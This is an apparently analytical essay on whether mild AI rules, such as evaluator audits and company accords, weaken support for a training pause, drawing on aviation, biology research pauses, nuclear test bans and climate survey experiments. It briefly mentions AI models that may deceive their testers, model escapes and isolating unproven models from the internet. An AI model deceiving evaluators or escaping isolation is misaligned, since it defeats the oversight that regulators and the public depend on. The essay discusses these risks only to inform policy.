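Tests of AI are also far less mature than those of aircraft. An aircraft engineer can calculate how often a sensor fails and what follows when it does, but nobody can yet do this for a model that may deceive its testers. Anthropic found its own tests of biological risk too weak to show whether the risk was high. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that under a fixed list of safety requirements, those that matter very little may take up 95% of a company's compliance work, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. Even a mature system can fail, as it did when regulators approved the MAX on the assumption that pilots would react within seconds.

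Anthropic tried to avoid the FAA's difficulties with delegation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework Anthropic published with the essay bars evaluators from having financial ties to the developer. A rating and assignment system would keep companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. This is stricter than the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, which both let developers choose their evaluators. But evaluators would still depend on developers for access and technical knowledge, and a government with few AI experts would struggle to check their work. Even at the FAA, 43% of staff who answered a draft internal survey thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry.

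Aviation offers a practical way to check for this kind of bias. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported similar quality findings whoever issued them, and in July it returned the whole task to Boeing. An AI regulator could send some models to its own testers and others to private evaluators, then compare the results. It would need far more than a few models a year for a reliable comparison, but it could have both groups test the same models.

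National interest can also make a regulator lenient. In May 2026 Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head, said, "It's important for the country that Boeing is successful", according to the Miami Herald. He could be right about that and about the safety of the higher production rate. But the American government also wants its AI companies to stay ahead of China, and an agency that shared this aim might hesitate to hold back a leading model.

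Amodei did not think the aviation model would always be enough. He wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as well as public safety, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He gave the example of severe biological risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the harm could be much greater than from hacking. He wanted today's rules to lay the foundations for a faster response, so he was deliberately trying to make them reinforce any later measures. In the essay, he did not specify who would decide that AI had become that dangerous, or by what test.

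## Biology: research pauses that ended when rules arrived

In American biology, pauses have sometimes come before the rules, whereas the FAA had its approval system and emergency powers long before it grounded the 737 MAX. Scientists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, and the government paused funding for some virus research in 2014. Each pause lasted until there were rules for the experiments, and the Ban Act would use the same arrangement for AI. But in May 2025 the government ordered another halt, even though it already had a review system.

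### The 1974 pause

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria, which copy this "recombinant" DNA as they multiply. Their usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread drug resistance or cancer.

In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they drafted an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* that July. The letter asked researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The letter asked only for careful thought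 before researchers inserted other animal DNA, and most genetic research continued.

Berg had no power to enforce the request. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

Biologists earn credit by publishing, and a paper on one of the deferred experiments would have revealed that its author had broken the pause. The gain from undetected cheating, as used in the earlier calculation for an AI slowdown, was therefore close to zero. An AI company, however, could still profit from training a model in secret and using it in-house.

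### Containment levels in place of a halt

The letter linked the end of the pause to an international conference, which gave researchers a date to work towards. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. They agreed that most of the paused experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched their estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

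The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which meant ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, sealed cabinets and a shower on the way out. Biological containment relied on strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In one class of weakened strain, at most one cell in 100 million could pass on the added DNA in outside conditions. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so even if all of it escaped, no more than about 10,000 cells would pass on the DNA.

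Researchers could make up for weaker containment of one kind with stronger containment of the other. To insert primate DNA, they could use either a P4 laboratory and a weakened strain, or a P3 laboratory and a strain that further tests had confirmed was weakened. A few experiments remained prohibited, including work with genes for potent toxins and the deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

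The guidelines therefore let most of the research continue, as deployment-side rules let AI training continue, but unlike those rules, they governed the experiments themselves. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule keeping unproven models in isolated facilities, as aviation keeps test flights away from cities. Asilomar is some evidence that such a rule could end a training pause, but weaker evidence that release reports or compliance audits could.

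### Looser guidelines and failed bills

The guidelines did not prevent another halt. Two weeks after NIH issued them, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, levels defined in the guidelines. A panel of residents then studied the risks, and in February 1977 the city let the work proceed under the guidelines and some extra safeguards.

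Over the next few years, new evidence made the hazard look smaller. In one test, government scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, when it moved most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* to the lowest level of physical containment.

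Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the research in 1977 and 1978, and none became law. Some would have bound private companies, which NIH could only ask to follow its guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the work, but withdrew support for his bill in autumn 1977. Scientists had lobbied hard against strict legislation, citing the new evidence on risk.

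This looks like political substitution, because the guidelines made it easier to argue that Congress did not need to act. But the case for a law was also weakening on its merits. Independent evidence like the polyoma test can show whether a danger has shrunk or people have just stopped paying attention to it, and recombinant bacteria have caused none of the epidemics that people feared in 1974.

Critics thought the system was too weak from the start. NIH was regulating research that it also funded and wanted to succeed. Most of the people at Asilomar were scientists with a stake in the work, and they left biological weapons off the agenda. Other scientists complained that the system was too strict. James Watson came to regret signing the letter, and laboratories without expensive containment had to postpone experiments that later proved safe. In hindsight Watson's complaint seems stronger,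 though nobody could have known that in 1974 without the tests.

The guidelines have lasted much longer than the pause. Institutions must still follow them as a condition of NIH funding, and laboratories must report serious accidents within 30 days, or immediately in more dangerous cases, according to NIH's comparison of old and new rules (2026). In August 2026, just over 50 years after the first version, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and cuts paperwork for low-risk research.

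### The funding pause of 2014

In 2012 two research groups reported that they had given H5N1, a bird flu virus, the ability to spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists call such experiments gain-of-function research because they give a virus a new ability. The work prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding new studies that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous and asked scientists to halt current ones voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). The pause covered experiments that would make these viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily between mammals through respiratory droplets. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*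 reproduces NIH's statement that such studies helped it judge which viruses could cause a pandemic, but that it needed to understand their risks better. NIH said it would keep to the pause until a public review of the risks and benefits had ended.

The pause initially affected 21 projects. NIH later exempted 10 of them, including work on animal models for MERS, which researchers needed to test treatments. The other 11 had to wait for the review, which took more than three years.

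In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework and NIH lifted the pause. Funding agencies had to refer a proposal to the department if they expected the research to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A panel then considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The department could support the project, require changes or advise against funding it.

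By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Critics blamed the referral stage, where the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether it needed review, although it may also be that few scientists proposed dangerous experiments. The critics pointed to bat-coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China, which NIH had helped fund and had judged to fall outside the framework. However strict the panel was, it could not affect projects that nobody sent to it, and a similar problem arises when a company runs its own tests.

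### The order of May 2025

The government published a stricter review policy in 2024. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump ordered a new halt instead. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) criticized "insufficient levels of oversight" under his predecessor and cited COVID-19 as a warning. Officials had to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until they had completed a replacement policy, due within 120 days.

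The halt was far broader than the one in 2014. It applied to research on any infectious agent or toxin that involved one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The list of outcomes closely follows one in a 2012 policy that had only required extra review, and only for 15 agents and toxins. The drafters thus had a definition ready to use, much as Cambridge had the P3 and P4 levels. Alarm about COVID-19 probably explains why Trump wanted a halt, but the 2012 policy helped determine which research it covered.

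Supporters of a pause could find this encouraging, because thirteen years of review policies had not made another halt politically impossible. The perceived weakness of those policies became an argument for one. But the order also kept anyone from learning whether the 2024 policy would have been adequate.

NIH enforced the order strictly. In June 2025 it ended some foreign projects, suspended the rest and allowed no exceptions. Staff at its infectious-disease institute had listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, a senior official ordered them to submit the full list. In a letter that year, ASM, the microbiologists' professional society, said that NIH had suspended "dozens of grants". It argued that this work was already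 under close review and that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests.

### A replacement that arrived late

| | 1974 | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the halt | Scientists | Federal government | President Trump |
| What it covered | Two types of recombinant DNA experiment | Experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS | Research that could make any pathogen or toxin more dangerous |
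| What was meant to end it | A conference on the hazards | A federal review | A new policy within 120 days |
| How long it lasted | 7 months | 38 months | Over 18 months by mid-November 2026 |
| What replaced it | Containment levels | Review before funding | A partial ban, with review of other cases |

The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025, but *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) did not appear until 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Even then the suspension continued. The 2025 order had said the suspension could not end before the new policy was issued, and the policy added that agencies must first issue guidance and a new independent review body must exist.

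The policy bans federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. Research that could "potentially" do so may go ahead if the review body finds that the ban does not cover it. The body has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases. The policy thus makes part of the pause permanent, as the 1976 guidelines did when they kept a few experiments off limits.

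Funded projects are also still subject to a conditional pause. If a project may now meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. A laboratory that ignores this federal condition can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop training was similarly conditional, but Anthropic could rewrite it.

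The scientist still makes the first decision about risk and must declare whether a proposal could be dangerous. The review body may audit up to 25% of negative declarations. At that rate, a scientist who made four false declarations would have a 68% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75⁴). The audits address the main weakness of the 2017 framework, in which the panel depended on funding agencies to refer cases.

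Both sides have complained about the wording. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that it would make the rules less clear. The policy puts no number on "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned research from research that can go to review. Campos made the same objection to Anthropic's use of "unlikely". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an ASM officer argued that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease.

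Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body. The policy sets the deadline for publishing guidance at 17 November in one part and January 2027 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date and says the suspension will be lifted once both the body and the guidance exist. But Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes that includes NIH notices up to 16 November, still describes the research as paused.

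### Few laboratories, one main funder and some agreement

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and their scientists knew one another. In 2014 NIH could identify every affected project from its own grant records. Frontier AI is similar in this respect, because only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs.

The government could enforce the pauses through funding, since NIH did not need a new law to stop a project it was paying for. The 2026 policy also covers some private work, which institutions with federal life-science funding must report, but it only encourages laboratories without such funding to follow equivalent procedures. The White House acknowledges in the policy that it would need legislation to stop all dangerous research in the United States. Private investors and customers pay for nearly all frontier AI training, so a similar funding rule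 would barely affect it.

Agreement among researchers seems to have mattered most in how quickly a pause ended. Many scientists disliked the 1974 pause, but the people who called for it were leading figures in the field who wanted to resume their experiments and organised the conference that would let them. Virologists in 2014 were split over whether the experiments were worth the risk, and the review took three years. In 2025 the scientists who lost their funding could not write the new policy, and the officials responsible for it faced few consequences when they missed their deadline. Three cases can't prove that these differences caused the delays, since the later reviews also covered harder questions. But an AI pause imposed by a government on unwilling companies would look more like 2025 than 1974, and its length would depend heavily on whether the officials writing the rules had any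 reason to finish.

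## Nuclear testing: a partial ban and the long wait for a full one

The US government could stop biological research by withdrawing funding, but nobody had similar power over American and Soviet nuclear testing. Each country would stop only if the other did. They informally paused testing from 1958 and agreed in 1963 to ban some kinds of test. A ban on all tests, signed in 1996, has still not entered into force. A test ban resembles a training pause because it restricts the development of new weapons and leaves existing ones alone.

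The 1963 treaty is some of the best evidence for the fear that mild rules weaken support for strong ones. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but testing continued underground for decades.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with almost twice the expected force. Its fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the inhabitants of another atoll. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, describes how public concern grew as people learned that fallout reached every part of the world.

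In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and concluded that 170 to 180 stations on land, with help from ships and aircraft, could monitor a full test ban. Inspectors would still have to visit some sites to tell explosions from earthquakes. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the two sides negotiated. The Soviet Union tested until 3 November, after which neither country nor Britain tested for almost three years.

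No treaty bound the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to their pause in testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the West did, and later warned that French tests, which began in 1960, might force it to resume. On 30 August 1961 it announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later, although neither the Americans nor the British had resumed.

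The pause seems to have postponed tests more than it prevented them. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 55 tests in 1957 and 116 in 1958, when governments knew a halt might be coming. The Soviet Union then carried out 59 in the last four months of 1961, so it had probably been preparing during the pause. The world total reached a record 178 in 1962. From 1959 to 1962 it averaged 63 a year, slightly more than the 1957 total. Critics of an AI pause expect a similar jump when it ends, caused by a compute overhang.

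### The partial treaty

Negotiators could not agree on how to check for underground tests. An explosion in the air scatters debris that other countries can detect, but an underground one may produce only a tremor. The United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory and eventually said it could accept seven a year. The Soviet Union, which suspected the inspectors would be spies, offered no more than three.

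According to the U.S. Department of State, Western governments also worried that unverified promises would give the public "illusions of secure progress toward disarmament". This worry is similar to Dickens's about reassurance, but the governments used it to argue against a full ban without inspections.

A partial ban avoided the dispute. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning atmospheric tests in September 1961, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, insisted on a full ban. In July 1963 he accepted a partial ban and refused to allow even one inspection. The three governments agreed on a treaty within 10 days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and it also banned underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

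Kennedy still needed the support of American military leaders to get the treaty through the Senate. Kimball and Boese (2003) write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that he won their support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. To get the partial ban, he thus committed to continuing the tests that a full ban would have stopped. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

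### More tests and less protest

The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's tally show that most nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests since |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| France | 9 | 201 |
| China | 0 | 45 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 11 |
| All | 600 | 1,456 |

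The second period is much longer, so it is fairer to compare the decades on either side of the treaty. Countries carried out 546 tests from 1954 to 1963 and 626 from 1964 to 1973. The treaty did reduce fallout, because the Americans, Soviets and British moved their tests underground. France and China never signed it and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but they carried out only 73 of the 528 atmospheric tests in history.

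Kimball and Boese argue that this success "unexpectedly tempered public pressure" for a full ban, because it removed the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Before 1963 parents could worry about radioactive strontium in milk, but afterwards tests mainly produced better warheads, which few people would ever see. Politicians could also point to a popular treaty as proof of progress, while the laboratories had money and the president's promise to continue.

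Polls fit this account. About four in five Americans supported the treaty by September 1963. The historian Paul Boyer noted that the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by the mid-1960s.

But these polls were about nuclear war, so they are only indirect evidence of demand for a test ban. The superpowers had also stepped back from the Cuban missile crisis, and the Vietnam War was drawing activists away. Boyer himself gave several causes for the decline. Some of the drop in public pressure was also reasonable, because fallout was a real danger to health and the treaty greatly reduced it. The treaty did much less about the arms race, the other reason to want a ban.

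### Whether a full ban was possible in 1963

The main reply to the substitution argument is that there was no achievable full treaty for the partial one to displace. Khrushchev had ruled out inspections, and the American military had demanded underground testing in return for accepting even a partial ban. Without the partial treaty, the most likely result in 1963 was more tests in the atmosphere. The substitution argument holds only if continued fallout would have pushed the governments to compromise on inspections within a few years. That is possible, since the two sides' proposals of three and seven inspections a year were not far apart, but nobody can check it.

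Defenders of the treaty also credit it with making later agreements easier. In its preamble, the three governments said they were seeking an end to all nuclear tests. The Nuclear Museum quotes the State Department as saying that the treaty "established an important precedent for future arms control". The museum also cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that the cost of underground testing helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

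The next limits on testing, set by treaties of 1974 and 1976, still allowed underground explosions of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. President Carter sought a full ban instead, but failed partly because of strong opposition within his administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The Senate did not approve the two treaties until 1990.

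Officials then used these limits to put off stronger ones. van der Vink and Paine report that when the first Bush administration submitted the treaties, it said that an undefined period of implementation had to pass before it could consider further restrictions on testing. This is more direct evidence of substitution than the polls, because officials cited a mild rule as a reason to wait. But Congress imposed a moratorium on testing only two years later.

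The 1963 treaty also contained a procedure for amending it. In 1988 six countries proposed an amendment that would ban underground tests too, and enough others joined them to force a conference in 1991. But each of the three original parties could veto any amendment, and the United States made clear that it would.

### What seismic monitoring changed

In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, often many kilometres down. An explosion pushes rock outwards from a shallow point and usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same initial jolt. Seismologists can therefore distinguish the two by comparing types of wave and estimating the depth. Small events are the hardest to identify because their signals fade into background noise and because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude.

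American tests after the Geneva conference showed that the experts had been too optimistic about identifying small events. Over the next three decades, better instruments and methods made this easier. In 1988 van der Vink's *Nuclear Testing* described "a revolution in seismic capabilities". Access also improved. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site with the help of Soviet scientists. In 1990 the two governments signed detailed protocols for verifying the 150-kiloton limit.

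Monitoring still could not catch every test. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that a full ban would need extensive networks inside each country and that some explosions might still go unidentified. Livermore designed nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in continued testing, but the point is sound. Every network has a size below which it can miss tests, and governments have to decide whether such small tests matter enough to justify having no ban. They would face the same question about small hidden training runs during a halt in AI training.

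A country can also make a large explosion look small. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026), describes how a tester could set off a bomb inside a large underground chamber, which muffles the shock before it reaches the surrounding rock. If the chamber reduced the signal tenfold, an explosion equivalent to 2,000 tonnes of TNT would look like one of 200 tonnes. The worldwide network built for the 1996 treaty can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it. The network might therefore miss this explosion, which it would identify if there were no chamber to muffle it.

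Better verification removed an argument against a full ban but was not enough to produce a ban. The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing for more than a year in the mid-1980s and carried out no tests in 1986, while the United States carried out 14 that year. Inspection was evidently not the only obstacle, as many American officials wanted to keep testing even if a ban could be verified.

### The freeze campaign

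Public pressure returned in the early 1980s with a broader demand. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that both superpowers halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Her proposal became the nuclear freeze campaign, on which Irreplaceable modelled its 2026 campaign against frontier AI development. In June 1982 between 700,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, ten states held statewide referendums on a freeze. It passed in nine of them and received about 60% of the total vote across the ten.

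Congress was more cautious. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one supporting President Reagan's approach to arms talks. In May 1983 it voted 278 to 149 for an amended freeze resolution, which would not have bound the president. The Senate voted 58 to 40 that October to set the idea aside. Three weeks after passing its resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The House has 435 members, so at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the MX money.

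Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982. The next year he endorsed the "build-down", a milder proposal from members of Congress that each side retire more than one old warhead for every new one. The proposal let legislators support arms control without supporting a halt.

Historians and social scientists disagree about what the campaign achieved. The sociologist David Meyer argues that politicians absorbed the campaign by adopting its language and turning its demand into support for arms talks. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives it much more credit, arguing that protest pushed Reagan towards negotiation and helped make the 1987 treaty eliminating a class of missiles possible. Others think Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev mattered more.

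Meyer and Wittner may both be partly right, because a campaign can help bring about talks without getting the halt it asked for. The United States carried out 18 tests in each year from 1982 to 1984, so the campaign, at its peak, did not slow testing. Its effect on the talks is harder to judge, since the fear of nuclear war that drove the protests also gave Reagan his own reasons to negotiate. The votes show that a legislator could support a freeze at little political risk and still vote to fund the next missile.

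### The 1996 treaty and the threat of new tests

A full halt came only as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990. A bipartisan majority in Congress imposed an American moratorium in 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025). Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The earlier national pauses probably made the full ban easier to negotiate.

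The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

Even so, there have been only ten announced tests since the treaty opened for signature, all by the three countries that have not signed. Testing has come much closer to stopping in that time, though the treaty is not in force, than it did after the 1963 treaty took effect. Much of this may be because the United States and Russia have not needed new designs, and the halt depends on voluntary national moratoria.

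That restraint weakened in October 2025, when President Trump announced he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, Fortune reported. President Putin then told officials to prepare proposals for resuming Russian tests, but said Russia would test only if the United States did first, according to the Associated Press.

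In February 2026 the United States accused China of a small, muffled nuclear test in June 2020. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that China and Russia deny testing. The CTBTO had recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart, far below the size at which it can identify a nuclear explosion, and could not determine their cause. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, the issue that divided Kennedy and Khrushchev, to settle such disputes, but they are unavailable until it enters into force.

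Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that, as of September 2026, the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year but was probably still considering its options. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

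### Visible harm and demand for a halt

The history of testing suggests that a rule may be most likely to weaken demand for a halt when it removes the visible harm but lets the activity continue. This would not apply equally to every deployment-side rule. Incident reports, if officials publish them, might strengthen demand by making hidden problems easier to see. The closest AI equivalent to moving tests underground is isolating unproven models from the internet, as OpenAI now does during frontier training. Isolation could prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would also prevent the kind of event that led members of both parties to demand action in September 2026.

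The history of nuclear testing can't prove this hypothesis. There is only one partial ban to study, with no comparable case in which Kennedy refused it, and other events could have reduced public concern after 1963. Even if the hypothesis were true, it wouldn't justify leaving people exposed to harm in the hope that they will demand a halt.

AI could provide a better test. If isolation works and escapes become rare, the hypothesis predicts that support for a pause will fall even if evaluators find that the isolated models are becoming more dangerous. If support fell only when evaluators found the models less dangerous, reassurance would be the wrong explanation.

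## Climate policy: experiments on whether small measures weaken support for large ones

Survey experiments can test on a small scale whether a mild measure weakens support for a strict one. This is hard to learn from the 1963 partial test ban, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group about a mild measure, tell the others nothing about it, and ask everyone about a strict one. Because the groups are chosen at random, they start out equally alarmed about the problem on average, so alarm is an unlikely explanation for a large difference in their answers. Many of these experiments concern climate change, where the strict measure is often a carbon tax.

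### An energy nudge and a carbon tax

A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. For example, a government can have electricity companies enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who had helped popularise nudges, noted that the claim that nudges displace stronger policies rested on a single newspaper opinion article. George Loewenstein, who had co-written the article, then tested the claim with David Hagmann and Emily Ho, as they recount in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*.

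Participants imagined that they were policymakers. Some could adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing. Others could adopt the tax, a renewable energy nudge, both or neither, and fewer of them chose the tax. In later versions, everyone decided whether to adopt each measure, and only the order of the decisions varied.

| Participants | Comparison | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
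|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Nudge on offer or not | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | Same | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online | Same, with the tax's costs to consumers spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online | Same, with the costs spelled out | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online | A pension nudge on offer or not, with the costs spelled out | 44% | 44% |
| 409 online | Tax first or nudge first | 61% | 43% |
| 321 policy-school graduates | Tax first or nudge first | 76% | 59% |

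The 8-point falls in the second and third rows were not statistically significant on their own. Across all the environmental comparisons, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the milder energy nudge first reduced support for the tax, an effect researchers call crowding out, but considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

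The graduates matter most for the political question because 54% of the full graduate sample had held jobs that influenced public policy. In this subgroup, the nudge significantly reduced support for the tax, and a pension nudge did the same to support for expanding social security, so policy experience evidently did little to prevent the effect.

It would be reasonable for support for the tax to fall if the nudge had made the tax less necessary. The last experiment, with 757 people, tested this by correcting participants' beliefs. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first, a difference just short of statistical significance. Support for the tax rose to 72% when the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and to 73% when they instead pointed out that the tax revenue could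 reduce other taxes. Support for the nudge barely changed in either case.

This suggests that false reassurance caused much of the lost support, and that honest information can reverse the loss while barely reducing support for the mild measure. Legislators who want both audits and the option of a pause could likewise state plainly that an audit law does not limit training. They would have to compete with more soothing messages, such as Mark Zuckerberg's about the White House Accord.

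### Reminding people of what they have done

People may also feel less need for a law if they think they have already done their share. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a campaign to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people there. Half of them read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, the rest either read about the campaign without a checklist or got no information about it. Stanford News (2017) reports that those who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax, whatever their political ideology. They were also more likely to think that individual action mattered more than government action.

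*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) covers more than 14,000 people in all. It reports that reminding people of their past energy saving reduced their support for climate policy, with larger effects among those who had done more. Werfel attributes the effect to a belief that there has already been enough progress. But he randomised only the reminder, because people had already saved energy or failed to. His result shows what happens when people think about past efforts just before they answer, which is weaker evidence that the efforts themselves had been reducing support for four years.

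A New Zealand survey of 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks", or small rural properties, found a similar effect. Researchers gave some of the owners information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that this information lowered their support for national climate policy, and was less likely to lower their support for biodiversity policy. As in the pension experiment, the effect was strongest where the small action and the large policy addressed the same problem. The published article, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), notes that national policies often have more potential to cut emissions than household measures.

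*Moderating spillover*, by contrast, reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely weakens support for climate policy and can strengthen it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one being that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry. If that finding carries over to AI, support for a pause should be less vulnerable than support for a carbon tax, because AI companies would bear most of the immediate cost. However, opponents could present a pause as a loss to ordinary users, as the four consumers who sued over an alleged slowdown agreement have done.

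The nudge experiments only partly support the idea that personal cost is decisive. Stating what consumers would pay cut support for the carbon tax by about 26 percentage points, but the nudge reduced support by roughly the same amount with or without that information. Cost may affect whether crowding out happens but not how large it is, or the results may differ because thinking about a household habit is unlike choosing between two government policies.

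### Voluntary company standards and demand for a law

The closest parallel to AI companies' promises is research on industry self-regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They varied whether companies had voluntary environmental programmes and measured demand for stricter government rules on six issues, including a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Fairly modest programmes reduced that demand in all three groups, most strongly when every company in an industry took part.

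Malhotra's summary for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) includes a simulation of how often supporters of regulation would dominate. Their chance of dominating fell to 4% if a whole industry adopted strict standards and to 16% if it adopted weak ones. It fell only slightly if just some companies adopted strict standards. Companies could therefore get most of the political benefit by agreeing on undemanding standards, provided they all joined.

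On this evidence, Anthropic's conditional promise of 2023 threatened legislation less when Anthropic was alone in making one than after its main rivals adopted similar policies. The White House Accord of September 2026 is closer to the more worrying case, because six leading companies signed it together and its commitments leave them free to train. But the officials in the experiment were answering a survey, whereas members of Congress had a summer of hacking incidents to consider, and several members kept promoting AI bills after the accord.

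Malhotra argued that the results may make it more important for outside bodies to monitor and audit what companies do. Published audits could stop an empty standard from reassuring anyone, but the accord does not require companies to publish their audits.

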